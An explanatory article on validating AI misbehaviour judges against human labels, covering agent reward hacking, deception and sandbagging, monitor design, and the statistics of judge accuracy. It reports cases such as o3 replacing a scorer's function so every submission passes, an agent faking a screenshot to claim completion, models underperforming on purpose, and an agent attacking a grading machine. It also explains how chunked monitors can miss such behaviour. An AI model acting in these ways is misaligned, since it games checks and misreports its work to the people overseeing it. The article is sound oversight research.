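# Validating AI judges of agent misbehavior against human labels

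## What a misbehavior judge does

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents a little more broadly, as AI systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world", and gives research reports, online purchases and software development as typical work. After a person writes an instruction, the agent issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. The software around the agent saves the instructions, the agent's messages, and every tool call and its result as a transcript. The transcript also includes the chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it acts or answers, if the developer makes it available.

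A misbehavior judge is a language model that reads an agent's transcript and returns a verdict on whether it shows a given misbehavior. Many papers call it a monitor. Someone has to read the transcript because the final answer often does not reveal how the agent got there. For example, a program that passes every test may be correct, or the agent may have rewritten the tests, and only the transcript shows which. Language models increasingly do this reading.

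People use AI to read agents' transcripts because there is too much for people to read themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The news outlet Semafor estimated that their total length equaled roughly 10,000 typical novels. The three investigators had six days on site and gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose work they found unreliable and hard to spot-check.

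Reading a sample of runs does not help much when the behavior is rare. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's collection of mostly software tasks. Someone who read a hundred of those runs at random would have about an even chance of finding no cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also warns evaluators that spot checks can miss rare behavior.

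### Reward hacking, deception and sandbagging

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a run in which o3 had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems in Rust. o3 noticed that its own code and the official scorer loaded the same software package, so it replaced the package's scoring function with one that always returned a pass. It wrote in its chain of thought that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". METR, which ran the task, has published o3's notes on this kind of exploit. In the notes, o3's first fake scoring function failed because the scorer required a different type of function, so o3 rewrote the fake to match. The Rust program it submitted was trivial, and the reported accuracy was always 1.0.

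The "reward" in "reward hacking" comes from training, where a high score strengthens whatever behavior produced it. Models aren't rewarded during an evaluation, but METR still uses the term there because it thinks a model that cheats on a test probably learned to do so in training.

Deception means leading someone to believe something that the agent's own information contradicts. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the most common deceptive failures in models now in use are simple ones, such as pretending to have finished a task. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recounts a more elaborate case from METR's files, in which an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was complete. Deception often accompanies other misconduct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents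 acting clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combine deception with overreach, in which the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. Robert Wiblin describes tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, in which many models learned that they would lose capabilities if they scored too well. These models answered questions wrongly on purpose, while avoiding scores low enough to look suspicious.

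All three are easy to confuse with honest failure, in which a run goes wrong through error, with no attempt to cheat or mislead. In one METR transcript, an agent says it cannot reach the required 90% accuracy and stops, though it had used about half of its token allowance and other models and people had done the task. The agent could have been sandbagging or could have given up too early, and METR cautions that such behavior can have entirely benign causes. The judge has to infer from the text alone what the agent knew and what it was trying to do.

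### From transcript to verdict

Most judges are general-purpose language models given written instructions. METR's judge is a convenient example because METR published its full prompts along with MALT, a set of labeled transcripts. People reviewed about a quarter of the transcripts by hand.

The prompt opens with a definition of the misbehavior. METR defines reward hacking as trying to solve the task in an unintended way that exploits the scoring system or the environment. The prompt then gives examples, such as modifying the scoring script, rewriting tests to make them easier, or accessing resources that should be out of reach. It also lists exclusions, such as using approximations that the instructions allow or adding new tests without changing the old ones. The sandbagging prompt excludes "just being honestly bad at the task". CAISI found that its judges did best with concrete examples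 of both what to flag and what not to flag.

A judge's prompt can define misbehavior narrowly or widely. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares a prompt that counts exactly two actions as manipulation with one that counts any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress. The wide definition covers new tricks that the narrow one misses, but it leaves the judge to decide what real progress is.

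Prompts also set how suspicious the judge is from the start. In *FrogNano* (2026), the judge reviews runs that simple rules have flagged, and is instructed that most are false positives and that its job is to throw them out. CAISI instead began developing its system with "overzealous" reviewers and reduced the false alarms by hand, because it preferred extra reading to missing a type of behavior entirely. Background information also affects how reliable the judge is. CAISI's judges had trouble working out from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and in hacking challenges they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution.

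The judge then receives the transcript, usually in pieces because a long one will not fit into a single reading. METR's system splits it into chunks and repeats the first five messages at the start of each, so that the judge always has the task in view. But the judge never sees the whole run at once, so if an agent copies an answer key in one chunk and uses it in another, each chunk may look harmless.

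For each chunk, the judge returns a suspicion score and a reason that helps a person understand it. METR's scores run from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating). The judge in *Hacking or Just Failing?* must also list the events that support its verdict before giving a score. Its prompt marks the agent's own writing as untrusted, a sensible precaution because much of the evidence comes from the agent being judged. METR also tried having the judge vote yes or no several times and using the share of yes votes as the score, but this cost much more and worked no better.

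The score may not be a calibrated probability, so the share of runs scoring 7 that involve cheating could be higher or lower than 70%. METR's judges rarely used the middle of the scale.

The evaluator must then combine the chunk scores into one score for the run. The simplest rule is to take the highest. This suits misbehavior that happens in a single place, but it makes longer runs more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each chunk of an innocent run has an independent 1% chance of a spurious high score, a run of twenty chunks has an 18% chance of at least one. Averaging can hide misbehavior that occurs in only one chunk, since one score of 10 among nineteen scores of 0 gives an average of 0.5. Some evaluators also combine scores across judges. CAISI pools scores from several models, which reduces the effect of an occasional error by any one of them, and it used their disagreements to find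 unclear rules in its instructions.

The judge flags a run when its final score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of misbehaving runs that the judge flags, but also raises the false positive rate, the share of benign runs that it flags wrongly. The choice of threshold depends partly on how many flagged runs staff can check. METR worked with a false positive rate of 5% because that was about as much as its researchers could check during an evaluation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses the same rate and sets a separate threshold for each judge, because a score of 6 from one model may not mean the same as a 6 from another.

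In many systems, a person makes the final decision. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, uses five judges in its more thorough setting, along with hidden tests and a check for edits to the test files. If any of these raises a flag, a human reviewer decides. CAISI has its judges return message numbers so that the reviewer can go straight to the relevant passage, and it stores the reviewer's decisions to test later versions of the system. Human review removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch misbehavior in runs that no judge flagged, because nobody reads those runs.

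### What people do with a verdict

The pipeline just described ends in human review, so a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read a transcript. That time can add up, because a 5% false positive rate produces 500 flags on 10,000 benign runs. A miss is more serious, since the run never reaches a reviewer.

Researchers can also use verdicts to estimate how common a behavior is. *BAITBENCH* (2026) consists of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and two judges decide whether each agent's improvement was genuine. The resulting reward-hacking rates range from 20.8% for the Kimi agent to 76.1% for Claude Opus. Individual verdicts matter little in such estimates, and misses can offset false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are extremely useful for this purpose, but that the ones they tested are not good enough for uses that require catching nearly every case. When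 a behavior is rare, however, the estimate can be far too high because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose one run in a hundred involves cheating, and the judge catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It will flag nearly 6% of all runs, about six times the true rate. An analyst can correct for this only with a good measurement of the judge's error rates. Comparing agents requires error rates for each agent, because a judge that misreads one agent's style more often than another's will distort the ranking.

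Evaluators also use verdicts to void scores. METR leaves successful reward hacks out of the capability results it reports. CAISI describes either discarding the affected samples or having a judge automatically mark them as failures. If the judge misses a hack, the agent keeps a score it did not earn, while a false alarm removes a legitimate score. METR notes that telling a clever optimization from a hack often takes specialist knowledge of the task, so the most inventive legitimate solutions are probably the most likely to be wrongly flagged. In a test for dangerous capabilities, these false alarms make a model look less capable than it is.

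To block an action, a judge must reach a verdict before the action runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks the riskier commands of the company's coding agent. Its targets are broader than the three misbehaviors above and include well-meant actions that go beyond what the user authorized. The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from real use, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped. Anthropic readily accepts the false alarms because the agent can respond to a refusal by trying another route, whereas a miss may delete something permanently. Still, the alternative is to have a person answer permission prompts, and people do this badly. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests. They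 stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a judge that follows the whole run, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something no user would approve. It can pause the session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm, but the pause interrupts work that may have been going for days.

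Training is the most demanding use of a judge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. When a judge detects cheating, developers can subtract reward or drop the example. The pattern of the judge's errors can matter more than their number, because the model can learn over thousands of attempts which cheating the judge misses. Wong and colleagues trained a small model against judges of this kind and found that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Artificial judges that were only 70% or 90% accurate but made random errors did as well as or better than real judges of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to learn. METR had warned in 2025 that penalizing the hacks a judge can detect encourages hacks it cannot detect. METR suggested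 using the judge's verdict to find and fix the flaw in the scoring instead.

A judge's stated reason is weak evidence that its verdict is right, since the same model wrote both. Agreement with a second method helps a little. METR once searched a set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, with a judge and by inspecting unusually high scores. Both methods found the same two reward hacks, the judge alone found two more, and the score search alone found one more. METR concluded that its counts might be serious underestimates, but it could not tell from the comparison how many hacks both methods had missed. Finding that out requires runs whose true status is known independently of the judge, either because people have read and labeled them or because experimenters planted the misbehavior.

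## What agreement statistics show and what they hide

An evaluator who knows which runs involve misbehavior can check the judge's verdicts against these known answers, called reference labels. Each run falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and the judge's verdict. The table gives the counts for a judge with a recall of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on 10,000 runs, 100 of which involve misbehavior.

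| | Misbehaving runs | Benign runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 87 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) | 582 |
| Judge passes the run | 13 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,418 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

- raw agreement = (TP + TN) / all runs = 9,492 / 10,000 = 94.9%
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 87 / 100 = 87%
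- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 495 / 9,900 = 5%
- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 87 / 582 = 15%

These statistics are all computed as if the reference labels were correct. If people mislabeled some runs, recall and false positive rate measure the judge's agreement with those people rather than its accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the table, so they stay the same however many runs the other column holds. Precision uses a row, which mixes the two columns, so it depends on the base rate. With R for recall, F for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

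precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 benign runs for every misbehaving one, so a small error rate on the benign runs affects precision more than almost anything else. A reviewer reads almost seven flagged transcripts for each real case. Better recall would hardly help, because a judge that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of only 17%. Halving the false positive rate without changing recall would raise precision to 26%.

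Raw agreement hides all this. The judge in the table agrees with the labels on 94.9% of runs, but a judge that never flags anything would agree on 99% and catch no misbehavior.

### Cohen's kappa and its alternatives

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to take account of the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. A University of York teaching page, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, illustrates the problem with doctors who review whether caesarean sections were appropriate. If two doctors each call 80% of the operations appropriate, and do so at random, they will still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

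kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ equals the judge's flag rate times the share of runs labeled misbehaving, plus the judge's pass rate times the share labeled benign. For the judge in the table, Pₑ is 0.0582 × 0.01 + 0.9418 × 0.99, or 0.933, and kappa is 0.24. For the judge that never flags anything, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.99, so kappa is 0 despite the high raw agreement.

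It also changes a great deal when the judge does not. Here is the same judge, with the same recall and false positive rate, on samples with different base rates:

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 95% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 94.2% | 66% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 15% | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

On the verbal scale that many papers use, a kappa of 0.82 is "almost perfect" agreement and 0.24 is "fair". A paper that validates its judge on a sample split evenly between misbehavior and normal behavior can honestly report the higher figure, but the judge's flags on ordinary runs will be much less reliable than that figure suggests.

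Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Suppose the judge and a person each flag one run in a hundred, but never the same run. They agree on 98% of runs, but kappa is −0.01.

Some researchers have dropped kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation samples are heavily skewed, and reports raw agreement and two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* likewise finds AC1 steadier than kappa when one category dominates. For rare misbehavior, though, this steadiness is a weakness. With two categories, PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, so it adds nothing to raw agreement. AC1 replaces Pₑ with 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' flag rates, and this is close to zero when both raters flag few runs. At a base rate of 1%, the judge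 that never flags anything scores 0.98 on PABAK and 0.99 on AC1, higher than the 0.90 and 0.95 of the judge that catches 87% of the misbehavior. The second judge's low kappa at least reflects that most of its flags are wrong.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers choosing a judge should abandon agreement measures and use Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

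J = R − F

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

The example judge has a J of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91 at every base rate. Kappa equals J when misbehavior makes up half the sample. If a judge's error rates are the same for two agents, the difference between their flag rates is J times the difference between their true misbehavior rates. With a J of 0.5, for example, the flag rates differ by half as much as the true rates.

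Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy and the higher F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is right for comparing how often models misbehave. It may be wrong for other purposes, because balanced accuracy gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, one more point of recall adds one catch in 10,000 runs, while one more point of false positive rate adds 99 false alarms. Staff with little time for review might sensibly choose B.

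### AUROC and the choice of threshold

The four cells exist only after somebody has chosen a threshold. AUROC instead measures how well the judge's scores rank the runs. To compute it, an evaluator pairs every misbehaving run with every benign run and counts how often the misbehaving one has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs where the misbehaving run scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The base rate does not enter the formula. For a judge that returns only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

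AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose one judge scores 90% of misbehaving runs above every benign run and scatters the other 10% at random among the benign scores. A second judge scores every misbehaving run above 95% of the benign runs but below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If staff can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, the first judge catches about 90% of the misbehavior and the second catches none. Evaluators who expect to work at a low false positive rate therefore need to measure recall at that rate.

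*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can rank responses fairly well and still misclassify many of them at a given threshold. The team combined reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets and tested six models as judges on about 5,000 responses from six of the datasets. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817, but at the common threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 35.3% of the benign responses because its scores were generally high. A higher threshold would have removed some of these false alarms.

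Pooling several datasets can distort AUROC too, because many of the pairs used to compute it then match a misbehaving run from one dataset with a benign run from another. A judge can do well on such pairs because one dataset is easier than the other. Quan and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results. This lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's score from 0.962 to 0.943 and raised GPT-5 Nano's from 0.817 to 0.857.

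The lowest false positive rate in their test was 2.2%, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which judged 93.4% of responses correctly. Even at that rate, it would raise about 218 false alarms in the example's 10,000 runs. If it also caught all 100 misbehaving runs, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

An evaluator who wants to know how common a behavior is, and has no use for the individual verdicts, can correct for the judge's errors. The method comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. The judge's flag rate q is made up of true and false alarms:

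q = R × b + F × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives the corrected base rate:

b = (q − F) / (R − F)

In the example, the judge flags 5.82% of runs. The correction gives (0.0582 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05) = 1%, which matches the true rate.

This works because the example assumes exact error rates. Suppose the evaluator believes the false positive rate is 4% when it is really 5%. The corrected estimate becomes 2.2%, more than twice the truth. If the evaluator believes it is 6%, the estimate is an impossible −0.2%. Mistakes about recall matter much less. If the evaluator believes recall is 77% when it is really 87%, the estimate is 1.1%. This is because most flags are false alarms when a behavior is rare, so the estimate depends on a small difference between the flag rate and the false positive rate.

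*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example of how much a corrected estimate can depend on very little data. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the same kind of test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gave a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without the one false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%.

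Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance explains why. With n runs that only the judge has read, m₁ labeled misbehaving runs and m₀ labeled benign runs, it is:

variance of b = [q(1 − q)/n + b² × R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × F(1 − F)/m₀] / (R − F)²

When b is small, the recall term almost vanishes, while the false positive term keeps nearly its full weight. If the judge is weak, dividing by (R − F)² enlarges all the terms. Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks only the q term. In the running example, 200 labeled benign runs leave a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points on a true rate of 1%, even with unlimited verdicts. Reducing that error to 0.25 points takes about 11,000 labeled benign runs. People could get the same precision without the judge by labeling about 1,600 runs chosen at random.

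*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval suited to small samples. To divide the labeling effort, it proposes that evaluators label a pilot set of about ten examples of each kind, estimate both error rates, and then label more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For rare misbehavior, that will usually mean benign runs. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels produce an interval ten percentage points wide, which is narrow enough to report a model's accuracy on a test but too wide to measure a behavior that occurs in one run in a hundred.

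Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit into a threshold for the judge's flag rate, then lower that threshold to allow for uncertainty. If the limit is 2%, the example judge should flag 6.6% of runs from an agent exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged runs, 50 labeled misbehaving runs and 200 labeled benign ones, the allowance lowers the threshold to 4.1%. Since this judge flags 5% of benign runs, an agent that never misbehaved would probably fail. With 2,000 labeled benign runs instead of 200, the threshold rises to 5.7%, and that agent would pass. Feng and colleagues found that every practical method they tried did worse than one given the judge's exact error rates.

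Evaluators can avoid some of this instability with prediction-powered inference, which compares the judge with people on a random sample of the same runs. In the notation of Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, slightly simplified, the estimate is:

b = h + λ × (q − qₛ)

Here h is the share of runs in the labeled sample that people labeled as misbehavior, qₛ is the judge's flag rate in that sample, and q is its flag rate over all the runs. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels. If they track them poorly, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

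Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge adds. If people label n of N runs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs, the labels are worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

When half of the 10,000 runs contain misbehavior, the example judge has a ρ² of 0.68, and combining its verdicts with 500 human labels gives an estimate as precise as about 1,400 human labels would give alone. When only 1% of runs contain misbehavior, ρ² drops to 0.12, and the same combination is as precise as about 565 labels. Arawjo advises against using a judge for such estimates when ρ² is below 0.2. The judge is still good for finding cases at the 1% rate, since reading the 582 runs it flags uncovers 87 of the 100 that contain misbehavior.

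#### Comparing agents

An advantage of Rogan and Gladen's correction over prediction-powered inference is that evaluators can reuse the judge's measured error rates on new runs. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when misbehavior is more common in the new runs than in the labeled ones, as long as recall and the false positive rate are unchanged. That condition often fails when the new runs come from a different agent. Suppose two agents each cheat in 1% of runs, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first agent's benign runs and 7% of the second's. If an evaluator measures the error rates on the first agent and applies them to both, the corrected estimate of the second agent's cheating rate is 3.4%.

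Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data. Two judges graded answers to multiple-choice questions from the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one comparison with shared error rates, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction also gave worse results than the judge's raw verdicts. Checking whether two agents can share error rates requires labels for both, so much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid has to be done anyway.

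Comparisons based on a judge's raw verdicts can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not differ, scored by judges with various biases. A sound significance test at the usual level would give a false positive in 5% of these comparisons. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts and had a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw verdicts gave false positives in about 37%. Kappa summarizes how often a judge errs but reveals little about whether it errs more on one group. Arawjo recommends applying a correction however good the agreement looks.

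### Which runs people label

Every formula so far depends on how the labeled runs were chosen. In many systems, people read only the runs that the judge flags. In the running example, they would read 582 runs, confirm misbehavior in 87, and know the judge's precision exactly, but they could not estimate its recall. The 9,418 runs that the judge passed might contain 13 cases of misbehavior, for a recall of 87%, or 1,300, for a recall of 6%.

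Medical researchers use the term verification bias for a milder form of this problem, in which patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of the 55 who have the disease, so its recall appears to be 91%.

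Weights repair the bias. Each labeled case counts for 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that it stands in for the similar cases nobody examined:

recall = total weight of flagged misbehaving runs / total weight of all misbehaving runs

In the scan example, the 50 confirmed cases represent 67 cases among the abnormal scans, and the 5 missed cases represent 50 among the normal ones. Recall is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%. The method works only if every run has a known, nonzero chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody sampled.

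The corrected recall may still be very uncertain. Cronin and Vickers note that it would be 87% with one missed case instead of five, and 100% with none. The problem is worse for agent transcripts because missed cases are so rare. Suppose people read all 582 flagged runs and a random 200 of the 9,418 others. About three times in four, they will find none of the 13 missed cases and estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, it will count as 47 missed cases, and the estimate will be 65%. Neither estimate is close to the true 87%. Even if they find none in the 200 runs, there could be as many as 140 missed cases, which would put recall as low as 38%. Evaluators can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and giving those runs smaller weights.

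Misbehaving runs are scarce, so researchers often build an enriched sample, in which misbehavior is far more common than in practice. Quan and colleagues, for instance, took 286 reward-hacking runs and 286 benign runs from METR's MALT. Enrichment does not affect recall or the false positive rate, provided that the sampled misbehaving and benign runs are each typical of their kind. It does change raw agreement, precision, F1 and kappa, so the values measured on an enriched sample do not apply to ordinary use.

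Weights also help here. Suppose a judge flags 87 of 100 misbehaving runs and 5 of 100 benign runs. To represent a base rate of 1%, each benign run must count 99 times, so the 5 false alarms become 495 and precision is 15%. With 4 false alarms, precision would be 18%, and with 6 it would be 13%.

Weighting cannot correct for runs that are atypical. If researchers found the misbehaving runs with a similar judge, the sample lacks the cases such judges miss, and recall will look too high. Unusually clean benign runs make the false positive rate look too low. For their benign runs, Quan and colleagues used only MALT runs whose sole label was "normal", which excludes innocent runs with other oddities. Those are probably among the runs most likely to cause false alarms in practice.

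### How many labels are enough

Because labels are expensive, many validation samples are small. A confidence interval shows how much a measured rate could differ from the true one by chance. The simplest textbook interval breaks down when a judge makes no errors, because its width becomes zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p in n runs, its 95% limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

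If a judge catches 87 of 100 misbehaving runs, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 79% to 92%. If it catches 26 of 30, almost the same share, the interval is 70% to 95%. Five false alarms in 100 benign runs give an interval of 2% to 11% for the false positive rate. With a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate in that range, precision could be anywhere from 7% to 29%, even if recall is exactly 87%.

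When a judge has made no errors, the calculation is simpler. If its true recall were 0.9, it would catch n misbehaving runs in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 29. So 29 misbehaving runs, all caught, are the minimum needed to show with 95% confidence (one-sided) that recall is above 0.9. By the same reasoning with 0.99ⁿ, it takes 299 benign runs without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 1%. A single error raises the requirement considerably:

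| Claim (95% confidence, one-sided) | Runs needed with no errors | Runs needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 0.9 | 29 misbehaving | 46 misbehaving |
| False positive rate below 1% | 299 benign | 473 benign |

A quick approximation, the "rule of three", is that zero errors in n runs rule out an error rate above about 3/n.

Researchers resort to enriched samples because random samples contain so few cases of misbehavior. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on its software tasks. At that rate, people would have to read about 4,100 random runs to find 29 cases. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, which may be enough for a common outcome. But at a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 runs has a 74% chance of containing no misbehavior, which would make it impossible to measure recall. Perfect agreement on such a sample is weak evidence,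 and Arawjo suggests adding one artificial false positive and one artificial false negative before applying the correction.

The intervals are valid only if nobody used the same runs to write the judge's prompt or pick its threshold. A developer who adjusts the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes will get an inflated result on those runs, so Arawjo advises keeping a separate set for tuning.

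They also assume that the runs are independent, but agent runs often aren't. If an agent attempts the same task ten times and finds the same exploit each time, a judge that recognizes the exploit will probably catch all ten. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between the judge's results on runs of the same task. With ten runs each on ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

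## How human labels are made and how far people agree

The statistics above treat the reference labels as correct. For ordinary agent runs, those labels usually come from people who read transcripts and apply written definitions. These people make mistakes and disagree with each other, sometimes more than they disagree with the judge.

### From codebook to final label

Labeling starts with a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains how to treat borderline cases. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents solving puzzles in which each agent held half of the information. Four experts labeled 100 of the conversations using a codebook that listed common borderline cases and gave worked examples from real transcripts. One rule was that a wrong final answer does not by itself mean that an agent made something up. The experts had to decide each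 label separately so that their view of one failing would not affect their view of the others.

If no codebook exists, researchers can build one from transcripts. In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents played a hidden-role game in Minecraft in which "imposters" must kill the other players without giving themselves away. Two of the game's developers separately read 48 game logs and listed the types of deception the imposters used. One listed 23 types and the other 28, and 20 matched exactly. They merged the finer types into broader ones and dropped the only type without a counterpart, which left 23, from faking a task to inventing an alibi. A doctoral student who had not seen this list then made another from five of the games. It matched 8 of the 23 types exactly, covered 11 more partly or under broader headings, and missed four rare ones. This suggests that another careful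 reader would recognize most of the same deception but divide much of it into types differently.

Annotators should work without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, gives each transcript to two experts who did not help build the tasks. Each expert chooses a label, lists the actions that support it, notes where the evidence is and writes a short rationale. The two then compare records and discuss every disagreement until they agree.

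With three or more annotators, the majority can decide the label. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents notice risks and act safely on them, three people labeled each item. All three agreed on 165 items, two of the three agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11, which reviewers settled. The team kept the final labels separate from the individual ones, which is good practice because overwriting the individual labels would have hidden the disagreement.

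Models can reduce how much people have to read by flagging suspicious passages, but this makes the labels less independent. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents could persuade, deceive or threaten other agents into approving bad proposals. Paid annotators first answered questions about a conversation on their own. They then saw passages that a model had flagged, with its labels, and said whether each label was correct. They accepted 76% to 89% of the labels, depending on the type. These rates may be too high because people saw the model's answer before giving their own. They also don't measure how often the model missed passages it should have flagged.

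### Cases that definitions have to settle

An agent may try to overwrite the scoring function with code that crashes, and so gain nothing. An evaluator who wants to void unearned scores can ignore this run, but one who wants to know whether the agent is inclined to cheat should count it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts only successful exploits as confirmed hacks, but its model reviewers can also answer "attempted hack" or "uncertain". If labels record the attempt and its outcome separately, both evaluators can use them.

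A hard-coded answer is hard to label when the task did not forbid it. If the instructions say only to make a program pass certain tests, an agent might write a program that just returns the expected outputs. A codebook that lists forbidden actions may not cover this. Huang and colleagues' definition would include it, because it covers any method that earns credit without meeting the intended evaluation protocol. The definition excludes unconventional methods that demonstrate the required ability, so the annotator has to know which ability the task was meant to test. Labeling is harder still when the task is badly made. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 broke into the machine that did the grading. The developers blamed their own task, which had left out required submission criteria. That omission may explain why the agent attacked the grader, but the attack still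 took place.

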